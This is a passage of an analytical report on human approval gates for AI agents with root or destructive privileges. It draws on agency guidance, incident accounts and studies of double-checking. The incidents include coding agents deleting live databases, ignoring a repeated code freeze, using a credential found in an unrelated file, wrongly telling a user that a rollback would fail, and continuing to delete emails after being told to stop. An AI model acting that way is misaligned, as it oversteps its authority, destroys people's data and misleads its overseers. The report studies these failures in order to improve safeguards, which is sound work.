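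Santos-Grueiro's tests support this premise, because a rule in the prompt did not reliably keep models within their authority. For OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people control through chat apps such as Telegram, IMDA recommends enforcing human approval through the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule in its prompt. It also recommends trying forbidden actions before deployment to see whether the restrictions work.

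The premise applies to approval itself. If only the prompt requires an agent to ask before it deletes something, the company has no approval gate, because the agent can still delete things without approval. Relying on the prompt may be good enough for drafting documents, but not for a production database.

Enforced rules can also miss unsafe commands. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, lets a developer permanently approve a type of command for a project, such as one that fetches a page of documentation. A later command might begin the same way and then write an unexpected file. A rule that compared only the beginning of the command would let it through every time. Tencent added a check that can require new approval when a command of an approved type looks suspicious.

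The agencies still recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules in prompts as one layer among several. IMDA notes that checks by a model can work better where nobody can define the risk precisely, as with harmful content. Deleting a database is easy to define, so there is little reason to rely on a prompt to prevent it.

### Someone should answer for the action

According to IMDA, organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. The agencies also want organisations to decide in advance who owns the risk and who answers for errors. Responsibility is harder to assign when several agents contribute to one result. If one agent retrieves the wrong record, a second plans a payment from it and a third sends the money, the logs may not show which step caused the error.

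A company can make someone accountable for an AI agent's actions without an approval step. For example, it can declare that the head of infrastructure answers for everything its storage agent does, as she already does for much of her staff's work. Approval adds a record that links a specific person to a specific action. The aim is what security specialists call non-repudiation, which means that someone who authorised an action cannot credibly deny it later.

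That record is misleading if the approver never looked at the request. NIST's Fisher and Galluzzo compare the problem to an attack in which someone with a stolen password floods the owner's phone with login prompts until she taps "approve". An agent that constantly asks for permission can similarly train its user to click "allow" just to keep the work moving. They conclude that this undermines the accountability approval was supposed to provide. The log then lists the user as having authorised a deletion, and she may be blamed for a decision she never really made. Her colleagues may also be less careful because they believe someone is checking.

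IMDA suggests tracking how often approvers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. It treats a low rejection rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, but the rate is hard to interpret on its own because approvers should also reject very little from a very reliable agent. Response time is more informative at the extremes, since nobody can evaluate a page of database commands in two seconds.

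The agent may also influence its checker. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes "human-agent trust exploitation" in its top ten for agents. Auth0, a company that sells login software, describes this as using an agent's persuasive and humanlike qualities to manipulate people into unsafe actions. This is another reason for the gate to show approvers the stored request, not just the agent's summary.

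Fisher and Galluzzo point to approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce interruptions. A person approves a series of actions once, and the agent then works within that plan. This can make the approval less precise. An approver who accepts the step "remove unused tables" has not approved the deletion of orders_2019, and she may not have known that the plan included it. A plan that lists the exact tables avoids this problem but gives the agent less freedom to adapt.

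The objection that approvers can be inattentive rules out requiring approval for every action. An organization could still require it for a few consequential actions, but whether people check even those carefully is an empirical question.

### Is "never" too strong?

Suppose an engineer starts a temporary virtual machine that holds only a copy of public code, gives an agent root access, and destroys the machine an hour later. Even if the agent erases the logs, deletes every file and breaks the operating system, the engineer will lose at most an hour's work. Requiring a colleague to approve each command would gain her almost nothing.

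The agencies recommend testing agents before production in sandboxes, which limit what a program can reach. Fisher and Galluzzo suggest a tightly controlled container as one place where a local agent can safely run code and terminal commands. Neither recommendation mentions root, but the same reasoning applies, because an agent's privileges inside a sandbox matter much less if it can't escape.

A machine is disposable only if it contains no credentials for other systems and no data that anyone needs or would mind seeing leaked. It must also be unable to reach the production network, and someone outside it must be able to shut it down. The agent must have root only inside the virtual machine, not on the computer that hosts it. Test machines often fail one of these conditions, for instance because a developer copied real customer records onto one or left a production password in a settings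 file. Fisher and Galluzzo worry that an agent might find a forgotten password of that kind.

The rule that an agent should never hold root access alone is easier to defend if it is limited to systems whose loss or exposure would matter and systems from which the agent could reach them. It would still cover nearly every production server.

### What official guidance asks for

The agencies go further than the rule by advising organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude administering a production server even with an approver. Yet much of their document concerns riskier uses. They recommend temporary credentials for privileged actions, approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, and approval by both several agents and a human when the stakes are high. This detailed advice is consistent with the low-risk limit only if it is meant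 for organisations that have decided to go beyond that limit.

They recommend preventing agents from resetting systems, opening outgoing network connections, deleting critical records or taking other high-impact actions "without prior human approval". The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Unlike a rule about root access, this exempts harmless root commands but covers high-impact actions that an agent can take without root, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of a company.

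The agencies do not require the approver to be someone other than the person who launched the agent, so a user who presses "allow" in her own coding tool could satisfy the recommendation as written. IMDA wants approvers to have enough expertise to evaluate the action, but it does not generally require them to be independent either. Both support human approval, but neither goes as far as maker-checker, which requires an independent checker.

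These are all recommendations. The agencies' document is general guidance and creates no legal duty, although its conclusion calls human oversight one of several "essential prerequisites". The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated in July that it "recommends" human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. IMDA writes that organisations "should" define checkpoints for high-stakes and irreversible actions, and describes its framework as a living document that collects emerging best practices. Summaries of OWASP's principles include human approval for privileged operations, the closest any of these sources comes to naming root access, but OWASP has no power to enforce its principles.

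NIST has committed itself to less. Booth and colleagues asked how to connect an agent's identity with a human's to support approvals, and the project is still gathering views. The NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs it, now reviews comments on a rolling basis instead of setting a deadline, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among companies and researchers who responded to a separate NIST consultation on agent security that agents pose new threats and that existing security practices remain relevant but need adapting. Their most frequent specific requests included minimum access, a layer of fixed rules enforced by software, and human oversight that varies with risk, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST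 RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Oversight that varies with risk does not require a person to approve every command.

### AI labs' rules for their own systems

AI labs already apply a version of the two-party rule to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, and the lab cannot take the copy back. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that access to research storage containing sensitive weights required approval from multiple parties. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced two-party authorisation for access to the weights of its most capable models.

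These rules protect one especially valuable asset and are not a general policy on root access. How much they restrain an agent inside the company depends on whose account the agent uses. If two people approve a researcher's access to the weights and she then runs an agent under her own login, the agent gets the same access even though nobody considered whether it should. An agent with its own account needs separate approval, and the lab also has to make sure that a researcher and her agent do not count as two parties.

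In the *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, the AI labs' industry body, told the US government that agent security is a "still nascent" field and that agents remain hard to evaluate for safety and security weaknesses. That uncertainty favours keeping a human approver for actions like copying model weights, where a lab could not undo a mistake.

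## Would a second approver have prevented the known accidents?

The agencies' guidance describes hypothetical accidents, but real ones have also happened. Assessing each one requires knowing how much power the agent had, whose credentials it used, whether anyone had to approve the action, what an approver would have seen, and whether anyone could undo the damage. Companies seldom publish all of this. In two of the cases below, the company involved denies that AI was the cause.

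### The AWS Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending, failed in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. The outage became widely known two months later, when the Financial Times reported it, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises that report, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to the system. Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. @IT describes the original task as fixing a minor bug.

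The agent had the same permissions as the engineer who ran it. The Financial Times reported that a change like this normally needs a second person's approval, but that the engineer did not need that approval here. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* adds that Kiro normally needs sign-off from two humans to push a change. If so, Amazon already had an approval rule, and the engineer's account let the agent bypass it.

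Amazon confirmed the outage to Reuters on 20 February 2026 and published a rebuttal the same day. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a command typed by hand. The company said the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts.

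These explanations are compatible. The role made the deletion possible, and if the Financial Times is right, the agent chose to carry it out. An engineer with the same role could have run the same command, but would have been less likely to rebuild a live environment to fix a minor bug.

Amazon responded with several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with the claim that the outage was simply user error, but this inference is weak because peer review is also a standard remedy for human mistakes. A more practical problem, noted by The Stack, is that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule applies to an agent's access. Also, a colleague who approves an engineer's production access for an afternoon does not approve each deletion an agent then makes under that engineer's login.

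Several facts remain in dispute or unknown:

- Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment, as TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out.
- Amazon employees told the Financial Times about a second outage, which involved another of the company's AI tools, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event hit AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere in Amazon, so the disagreement is about which part of the company it affected.
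- Nobody has said publicly whether Kiro asked the engineer for permission. If it did and the engineer agreed, the outage is also a case of a user approving a harmful action by their own agent.

An independent approver would probably have prevented this accident, because a colleague had good reason to ask why a small repair required deleting a live environment. A role with correctly configured permissions would probably have prevented it too. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production.

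*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported four high-severity incidents on Amazon's retail website in a single week in March 2026. Amazon says that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer carried out the change, so tighter permissions for the AI would have made no difference. A second engineer might have caught the error, unless she relied on the same wiki. Amazon also denied reports that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

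### Replit: eleven warnings and no gate

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs software from plain-language instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was using it to build an app. SaaStr reports that after nine days of work the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software, and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters.

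Replit had no way to enforce the freeze, which existed only in Lemkin's prompts. The agent had direct access to the live database, and when some of its queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands.

If Replit had asked Lemkin first, the request would have alerted him that the agent was ignoring his freeze on all changes. But the development version of the app shared a database with the live one, which SaaStr admits it had never imagined. Outside a freeze, Lemkin could easily have approved "recreate the tables", believing that the agent was working on a test copy. To be useful, the request would have had to state that the database was live and how many records it held. An independent checker with a developer's knowledge might have known to ask about this, but Lemkin was building the app without a developer.

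The damage turned out to be reversible. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told Lemkin a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. It was sceptical of the incident as a whole, noting that Lemkin had not published his full sequence of prompts, and it thought "production" overstated the status of a project he had built so quickly.

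Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, took the complaint more seriously. In a post that NDTV reproduced, he wrote of the deletion, "Unacceptable and should never be possible." He announced automatic separation of development and live databases and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything, but he did not announce a second approver. According to Replit's current documentation, once a user has published an app, later development changes do not directly modify its live data. This separation protects users who would not have understood an approval request. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode can enforce a freeze.

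### PocketOS: a forgotten key

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, had an agent working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single command. The volume held the production database, which was gone in nine seconds. Farrant (2026) reported in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* that no human had approved the deletion.

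Nobody had given the agent that token for its task. Fisher and Galluzzo of NIST described this danger, in which an agent with limited access finds a forgotten credential.

Crane and Railway agree that the token could delete production data but disagree about why. Crane says he created it only to add and remove web domains, and that Railway gave no warning that the token could do more. He writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource, which makes every token "effectively root". Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He says the token had account-wide access, the broadest kind available, and that Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace or project, which a customer could narrow further to one environment. He concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious and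 that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the job required.

Even the narrower token might not have protected the database. Apart from a login system meant for third-party apps, the options Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works but not what it can do there. If Crane's domains belonged to the production environment, a token limited to that environment could still have deleted the volume. A token that permitted only domain changes would have prevented the accident.

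Whether an approver would have stopped the deletion depends on what the request showed. The command identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, without a name or the word "production". When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is poor evidence of what caused its behaviour, but the agent could have made the same error in a request for approval. An approver who read "delete staging volume" might well have agreed. Railway, however, knew which environment the volume belonged to and could have shown this to the approver.

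A gate at Railway would also have been harder to avoid than one in Cursor, because the token worked from any program that could reach Railway. Crane cites an earlier case in which Cursor's agent ran commands for a user who had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". In December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in the mode that was supposed to restrict the agent. Crane also demands that destructive operations require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, for example by text message or email.

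Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they disappeared with it, and Crane had to use a copy that was three months old. His customers had no record of the people who arrived on Saturday morning to collect rental cars. He spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway also keeps separate disaster backups offsite, and Abdelwahab says the company has since recovered all the data. The data came back after two days, according to Panorama's *Reality svedese, sparita un’intera stagione*.

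Railway's main fix was to give users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, even when the command is sent through the programming interface. Previously, only deletions made in the dashboard had this delay, and those sent through the interface took effect at once. Crane noticed the loss and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so with the delay he could probably have restored the volume the same afternoon.

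### 48,000 files and a script that looked careful

In September 2026 a developer described on Reddit how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had destroyed his project. He has since deleted the post, and the press accounts are all based on it, so the details depend on his word alone. He had asked for eleven repairs to software for analysing historical stock-option prices. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, he told the agent to work on copies and leave the live files alone. Ten repairs went well. The eleventh required a fresh copy of the test environment. The existing program for making one could not update the old copy in place, so the agent wrote its own script to remove the old copy.

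The old copy held 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows folder that looks ordinary but leads to another location, in this case the developer's live files. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* explains that the script was meant to avoid following symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer, but that Windows treats junctions differently. The script followed the junctions and deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, 48,218 of them live. It also destroyed the project's version history, stored in Git, and the developer had no remote copy. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported that he admitted he had not been using GitHub properly.

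Most competent reviewers would probably have approved the request. The agent needed to delete the old copy, and the script contained a precaution against exactly this kind of accident. To refuse it, a second approver would have had to remember that junctions are not symbolic links and know that this folder contained junctions.

The approver might have caught the problem if the gate had first run the script in a mode that only listed what it would delete. She would have seen 55,550 files where she expected about 7,300, and would not have needed to understand junctions to see that something was wrong. But software could also make that comparison and stop the script without her.

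The simplest protection would have been a sandbox that let the agent read the live files but not change them. The developer had already asked the agent not to change them, and file permissions could have enforced that. He could also have restored his work from a current copy on another machine, though the copy would not have prevented the deletion.

### The lost television season

In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed the premiere of a new season of the reality competition The Challenge from 22 November to 2027 because the edited episodes had disappeared. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished season. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* repeats Aftonbladet's estimate that several hundred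 days of work were lost.

TV4's explanation changed over time. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, the broadcaster first said it knew nothing about any AI involvement. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an AI agent had acted on its own, and said the main problem was that Mastiff's backup had failed. Later TV4 announced that its investigation pointed to "the human factor" at Mastiff and not to AI. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment. Lindqvist's statement is consistent with someone having directed an agent badly, but TV4's later statement is not. Panorama notes that neither version has independent confirmation.

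It is impossible to judge whether an approver would have helped, because nobody has published the command, the account that ran it, or the task behind it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that the raw footage survived, so the editors can cut the season again. A working backup of the edit would have spared them that work, whoever or whatever deleted the files.

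### Which control would have worked?

The table lists a judgement on each control, which assumes an attentive approver and is based on incomplete accounts of the accidents. Hindsight also makes approval look more effective than it would have been, because a reader who knows the outcome can easily spot the request that caused the accident.

| Accident | Independent approval | Narrower permissions | Sandbox | Backups or delayed deletion |
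|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Cost Explorer | Probably | Probably | Unlikely, since the repair was to a live system | Unclear |
| Replit | Probably, because of the freeze | Yes | Yes, with a separate test database | Yes; Lemkin recovered the data |
| PocketOS | Only if the request identified the volume correctly | Yes, with a token for domains only | Yes, if it kept the token out of reach | Yes |
| 48,000 files | Doubtful | Yes, with read-only access to live files | Yes | Yes |
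| The Challenge | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |

The AWS accident is the strongest argument for approval. The agent's job was to change a live system, so it needed some power over that system, and a colleague could have judged whether this change made sense. A narrower role might have allowed edits but not the deletion of a whole environment. However, setting the right permissions in advance for every repair is harder than asking someone to review the rare request to delete everything.

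Narrower permissions would have been a better remedy than a second approver in the Replit and PocketOS accidents. Neither agent needed to delete live data to do its work, so the companies could have removed that permission with little disruption. The restriction would also have worked at any hour and with an inexperienced user. An approver would have been useful mainly as a backup in case someone misconfigured the permissions, as Amazon says happened with its engineer's role.

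A sandbox is the natural choice for the 48,000 files, because the agent had a legitimate reason to delete files in one folder and none to touch the others. But a sandbox protects only the work done inside it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, tried the OpenClaw assistant on a small trial inbox, where it behaved as intended. TechRadar reports that when she moved it to her real inbox, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails and did not stop when she told it to.

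Backups are the only control that would clearly have helped in the Swedish case. They also cover the widest range of causes, since they work equally well after a human error, a disk failure or an agent's mistake. But they have to be stored where the agent cannot delete them. PocketOS's ordinary backups were not, and it seems that DataTalks.Club's were not either. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (alexeyondata, 2026) reports that Claude Code deleted DataTalks.Club's live infrastructure, database and snapshots together. Backups also cannot undo a data leak or a payment that has already gone out, and they do not prevent an outage while someone restores the data. PocketOS eventually got its data back, but its customers still had problems that Saturday.

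### Why accident reports cannot give a rate

These stories show that such accidents happen, but not how often. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many times agents held similar privileges and did no harm. Five accidents would be alarming among 1,000 deletions by agents, but much less so among ten million. Comparing agents with human administrators would require the same figure for the humans. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, according to The Decoder, but its public rebuttal contains no error rates for work done with or without them.

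The accidents that become public are also an unrepresentative sample. Lemkin and Crane posted about theirs on X, and a database that vanishes in nine seconds is newsworthy. Large companies have less reason to volunteer their failures. The Stack counted only about one full public post-mortem a year on AWS's incident page. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, published a collection of serious incidents from October 2024 to February 2026 under the title "Coding Agent Horror Stories", according to @IT. The collection is useful for seeing what can go wrong, but it leaves out uneventful use.

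Incident databases have the same biases because they draw on the press. *Incident 1442* (2026), the AI Incident Database's entry on the Kiro outage, lists five reports. Three are news stories based on the Financial Times article and a fourth is Amazon's reply, so the number of reports is weak evidence of independent confirmation. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is an AI-generated summary from a monitor that collects news automatically. It records significant data loss, but Railway says it recovered everything.

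Companies can also change their own records. Fortune (2026) relayed reports that an internal Amazon document about the retail outages had originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. According to CNBC, someone removed the reference before the meeting to discuss the incidents. Outsiders cannot tell whether the deletion was a correction or an attempt to protect the company's AI products.

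Public accident cases are poor evidence of how often existing approvers catch bad requests. If an approver refuses a disastrous deletion, there is no accident to report, and if she approves it, the company may describe the result as human error and never mention the approval. Estimating how often approvers catch bad requests requires settings where someone knows how many of them were made.

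## How often does a second person catch what the first one missed?

Researchers can measure how often a checker catches errors by planting a known number and counting how many the checker finds. They have done this mostly with nurses and laboratory volunteers, so applying the results to people who approve actions on servers takes some judgement.

### The arithmetic of a second checker

Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes to its servers in a year, and 100 of them are harmful. A checker who catches 60% of harmful changes refuses 60 of them and lets 40 through. A second checker with the same catch rate, whose misses are independent of the first's, refuses 24 of those 40, so 16 get through.

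A second checker with exactly the same blind spots as the first misses the same 40 changes and adds nothing. Most real pairs probably fall between this case and fully independent checkers. Suppose neither checker can recognise 30 of the 100 harmful changes because neither knows the facts that make them dangerous, and each overlooks one in seven of the other 70 at random. Each still catches 60%, but about 31 harmful changes get past both, because the second checker catches nearly all of the first's random misses but none of the 30 that neither can recognise.

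The calculation also assumes that people work as hard in a pair as they do alone. If each relies on the other and their individual catch rates fall to 35%, about 42 harmful changes get through, more than with one careful checker. The pair does better than that checker only if each person catches more than about 37%.

| Checkers | Catch rate of each | Harmful changes that get through, out of 100 |
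|---|---|---|
| One | 60% | 40 |
| Two, independent | 60% | 16 |
| Two, sharing 30 blind spots | 60% | 31 |
| Two, with identical misses | 60% | 40 |
| Two, independent but less careful | 35% | 42 |

A second checker also wrongly refuses some harmless changes. If each checker refuses 1% of the 9,900 harmless changes, one checker blocks 99 of them and two independent checkers together block about 197.

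### Nurses who check each other

Many hospitals require a second nurse to verify a drug before the first one gives it. The most direct test of this rule is a randomised trial by Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026), *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking*. They put 82 nurses from two children's hospitals through two-hour simulations in which some of the drugs, doses or patients were wrong. The nurses worked in pairs. Sometimes they checked alone, and sometimes they double-checked independently, with each nurse going through every detail separately. The simulations included 640 chances to catch an error.

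Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs checking independently caught 77.7%. The second nurse therefore caught about a third of the errors that a single nurse would have missed. If each nurse had caught 66.3% and their misses had been unrelated, pairs would have caught about 89%, so the second check achieved roughly half of the possible gain. Double-checking took about five minutes longer per set of medications.

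Only experienced nurses benefited from double-checking, which raised their catch rate from 63.2% to 82.5%. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73.0% of errors alone and 67.0% with double-checking, a difference that could be due to chance. They also caught 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first of two checkers. Psychologists call this social loafing, a drop in individual effort when people share a task.

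Westbrook (2026) argues in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* for ending mandatory double-checks. She writes that nurses in the trial were 10% less likely to detect errors in pairs than alone. That figure seems to describe each nurse individually, because a pair together caught more errors than a nurse alone. The trial is better evidence against always requiring a double-check than against a second check by someone experienced.

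Her argument is stronger when it comes to what happens on real wards. Her team had earlier watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses to about 1,500 children in a hospital that required independent double-checks for nearly 70% of doses. Only 1% of the required checks were independent. Another 93% were what researchers call primed checks, in which one nurse told the other something about what to expect, such as the drug's name or the dose.

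These required checks made no detectable difference. Observers counted 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without one. The rates are high because any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error. Only 231 of the 3,563 doses lacked a complete check, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. When double-checking was optional, the doses nurses chose to double-check had 29 errors per 100, against 37 for the others. Nurses may have asked for help when they were unsure and paid attention to the answer, or more careful nurses may have asked more often.

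Westbrook also cites a US children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk drugs. Researchers followed 4,417 children over 40 months and found no increase in errors or deaths. This gives some support to dropping the rule, although the result comes from a single unit.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm. It rated only three of the studies as good. One of these found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and one measured only whether nurses followed the double-checking rule. *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, a reply in the patient-safety magazine PSQH, disputes this count and says that both of the good studies that measured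 effectiveness found a benefit.

One of those two was a simulation with 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018). Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs noticed one planted error, compared with 2 of the 22 pairs assigned to single checks, so two thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed it. According to PSQH, double-checking pairs also caught a more obvious error, a wrong vial, more often than single-checking pairs.

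A second check can reduce errors but take many hours of staff time for each error it prevents. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 with single checks. At six minutes per check, Westbrook's lower estimate, preventing one error would take more than 100 hours of a second nurse's time. That is excessive for a vitamin tablet but could be worthwhile for a drug that is fatal at the wrong dose.

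How many errors the second person catches also depends on what they have to do. *Opioid Room of Horrors* reports a simulation in which hospital staff performed a median of one of the seven steps in a double-check. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* describes an experiment on wrong-patient errors in which second nurses caught 15% of the errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that told them to verify the patient's identity. For a database deletion, this favours asking the approver to confirm which database the command will delete, instead of asking whether the request looks right.

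In a more favourable example, systematic cross-checking between doctors reduced adverse events by 40% in a trial with 1,680 patients in six emergency departments, according to AJMC's *Physician crosschecking reduces adverse events in emergency departments*. *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events* (Bejaimal and Cheung, 2018) reports that most of the reduction was in near misses. Doctors who review a case together can question the diagnosis, whereas a nurse comparing a label with a chart is mainly looking for a mismatch.

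### Why people do less when they share a check

Experiments at the Technical University of Berlin measured effort directly. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 volunteers run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. One of the volunteers' three tasks was to verify an automated system's decisions, which meant opening two sensor readings each time. Some did this alone, while others believed that a partner at the next desk was verifying the same decisions and only the team's result would count.

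Of 144 decisions, volunteers working alone fully checked 112 on average, and those with a partner checked 85 each. Partners together covered 125, which was not significantly better than one person alone. If two people had each checked 112 and their gaps had been independent, they would have covered about 137. As the session went on, volunteers with partners checked slightly less and those working alone checked slightly more.

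The automation in that experiment never failed, so the results show how much people checked but not what they caught. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) included failures. Volunteers who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the team did no better than one person. When volunteers expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as well as people working alone, and two people again did better than one. An approval gate already records who approved what, and these results suggest that the record could improve checking if approvers know that someone will review their individual decisions.

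Sharing a task does not always reduce effort. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked volunteers to find the letter E in noisy images designed to resemble mammograms, only 10% of which contained one. Some volunteers worked alone. Others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team but did not see their partner's results. Those working alone found 40% of the targets. Pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 65% that two independent solo inspectors would have found.

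In these pairs, the first inspector found about half of the targets, and the second found roughly 42% of those the first had missed. This is probably close to the best case for independence, because the partners worked on unconnected computers and Cymek combined their results afterwards. Neither could defer to the other or persuade the other to let something pass.

A second experiment showed volunteers the marks of a supposed first inspector. The marks were correct for three quarters of the session and then stopped, although targets remained. The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds per image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. After the marks stopped, they found 34% of the targets, while people working alone found 36%, so their speed had no clear effect on what they caught. In an earlier study that Cymek describes, volunteers who had other tasks at the same time cut back their second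 check much more. An administrator who approves requests between other jobs is in a similar position.

Adding still more people may not help. Cymek and her colleagues describe a model by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which each additional person is assumed to make everyone about 15% less reliable. In that model, two or three people do better than one, but larger groups eventually do worse. This is a reason not to assume that requiring five approvals is safer than two.

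### Rare problems are easier to miss

In the nurses' trial, there were 640 chances to catch an error in 1,160 doses, so nurses had reason to expect errors often. An approver of server changes may see hundreds of harmless requests before a dangerous one. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) tested how rarity affects people searching for a tool in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

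According to *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), people who rarely find a target tend to stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one. Some of the misses are hasty answers, and in later experiments people caught many of their own mistakes when they could correct their last response. This supports giving approvers a few minutes to withdraw an approval before the command runs.

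Even when dangerous requests are common, a particular kind of danger can be much rarer, and people are more likely to miss what they rarely see. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players searching for 78 kinds of illegal item in a game spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An approver might therefore usually notice a missing backup, which happens every month, but miss a cleanup script that follows a folder link into live files.

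*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including having two people search together. Only inserting short periods with many targets and feedback improved detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. Airports similarly insert fake weapons into X-ray images. A company could plant harmful requests and block them from running even if approved. A planted request to delete the wrong database would show which approvers read it, while AWS's test requests show only which approvers still respond.

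The size of the rarity effect probably does not carry over to server requests, because the name of a database is written on the request, whereas a tool in a cluttered photograph is hard to see. But like someone searching photographs, an approver who expects every request to be harmless has a reason to stop early, so a test in which half the requests are harmful would probably overstate an approver's catch rate at work.

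### Does a second official prevent corruption?

With fraud, the second person may notice the wrongdoing and still approve it. If one official in five would take a bribe, and officials decide independently, only one pair in 25 would both take it. But real colleagues can talk to each other, and a briber can pay both, so their decisions may not be independent.

In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011), Jan Schikora found that requiring two people to make the official's decision together in a standard laboratory bribery game increased corrupt choices. In the messages the partners exchanged, arguments about personal profit dominated and crowded out concern for the people the corruption would hurt.

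A second official can make corruption easier in several ways. Each can feel less guilty because the other agreed. Refusing a bribe also costs a colleague money, so an official who would have refused it on his own may go along. Two officials who work together for years can learn whether the other would take bribes, and each then has a reason to protect the other from discovery.

The game is a poor model of most approval gates, because the partners made one decision together and shared the proceeds. Under maker-checker, the maker has to file a request first, which an honest checker can report. A maker who asks to delete a database also usually has no proceeds to offer the checker. The game is more relevant to theft, for example when two administrators could sell customer data. For such actions, NIST's suggestion of rotating the approvers makes sense because it gives any two people less time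 to agree to collude.

### Three people with the same wrong belief

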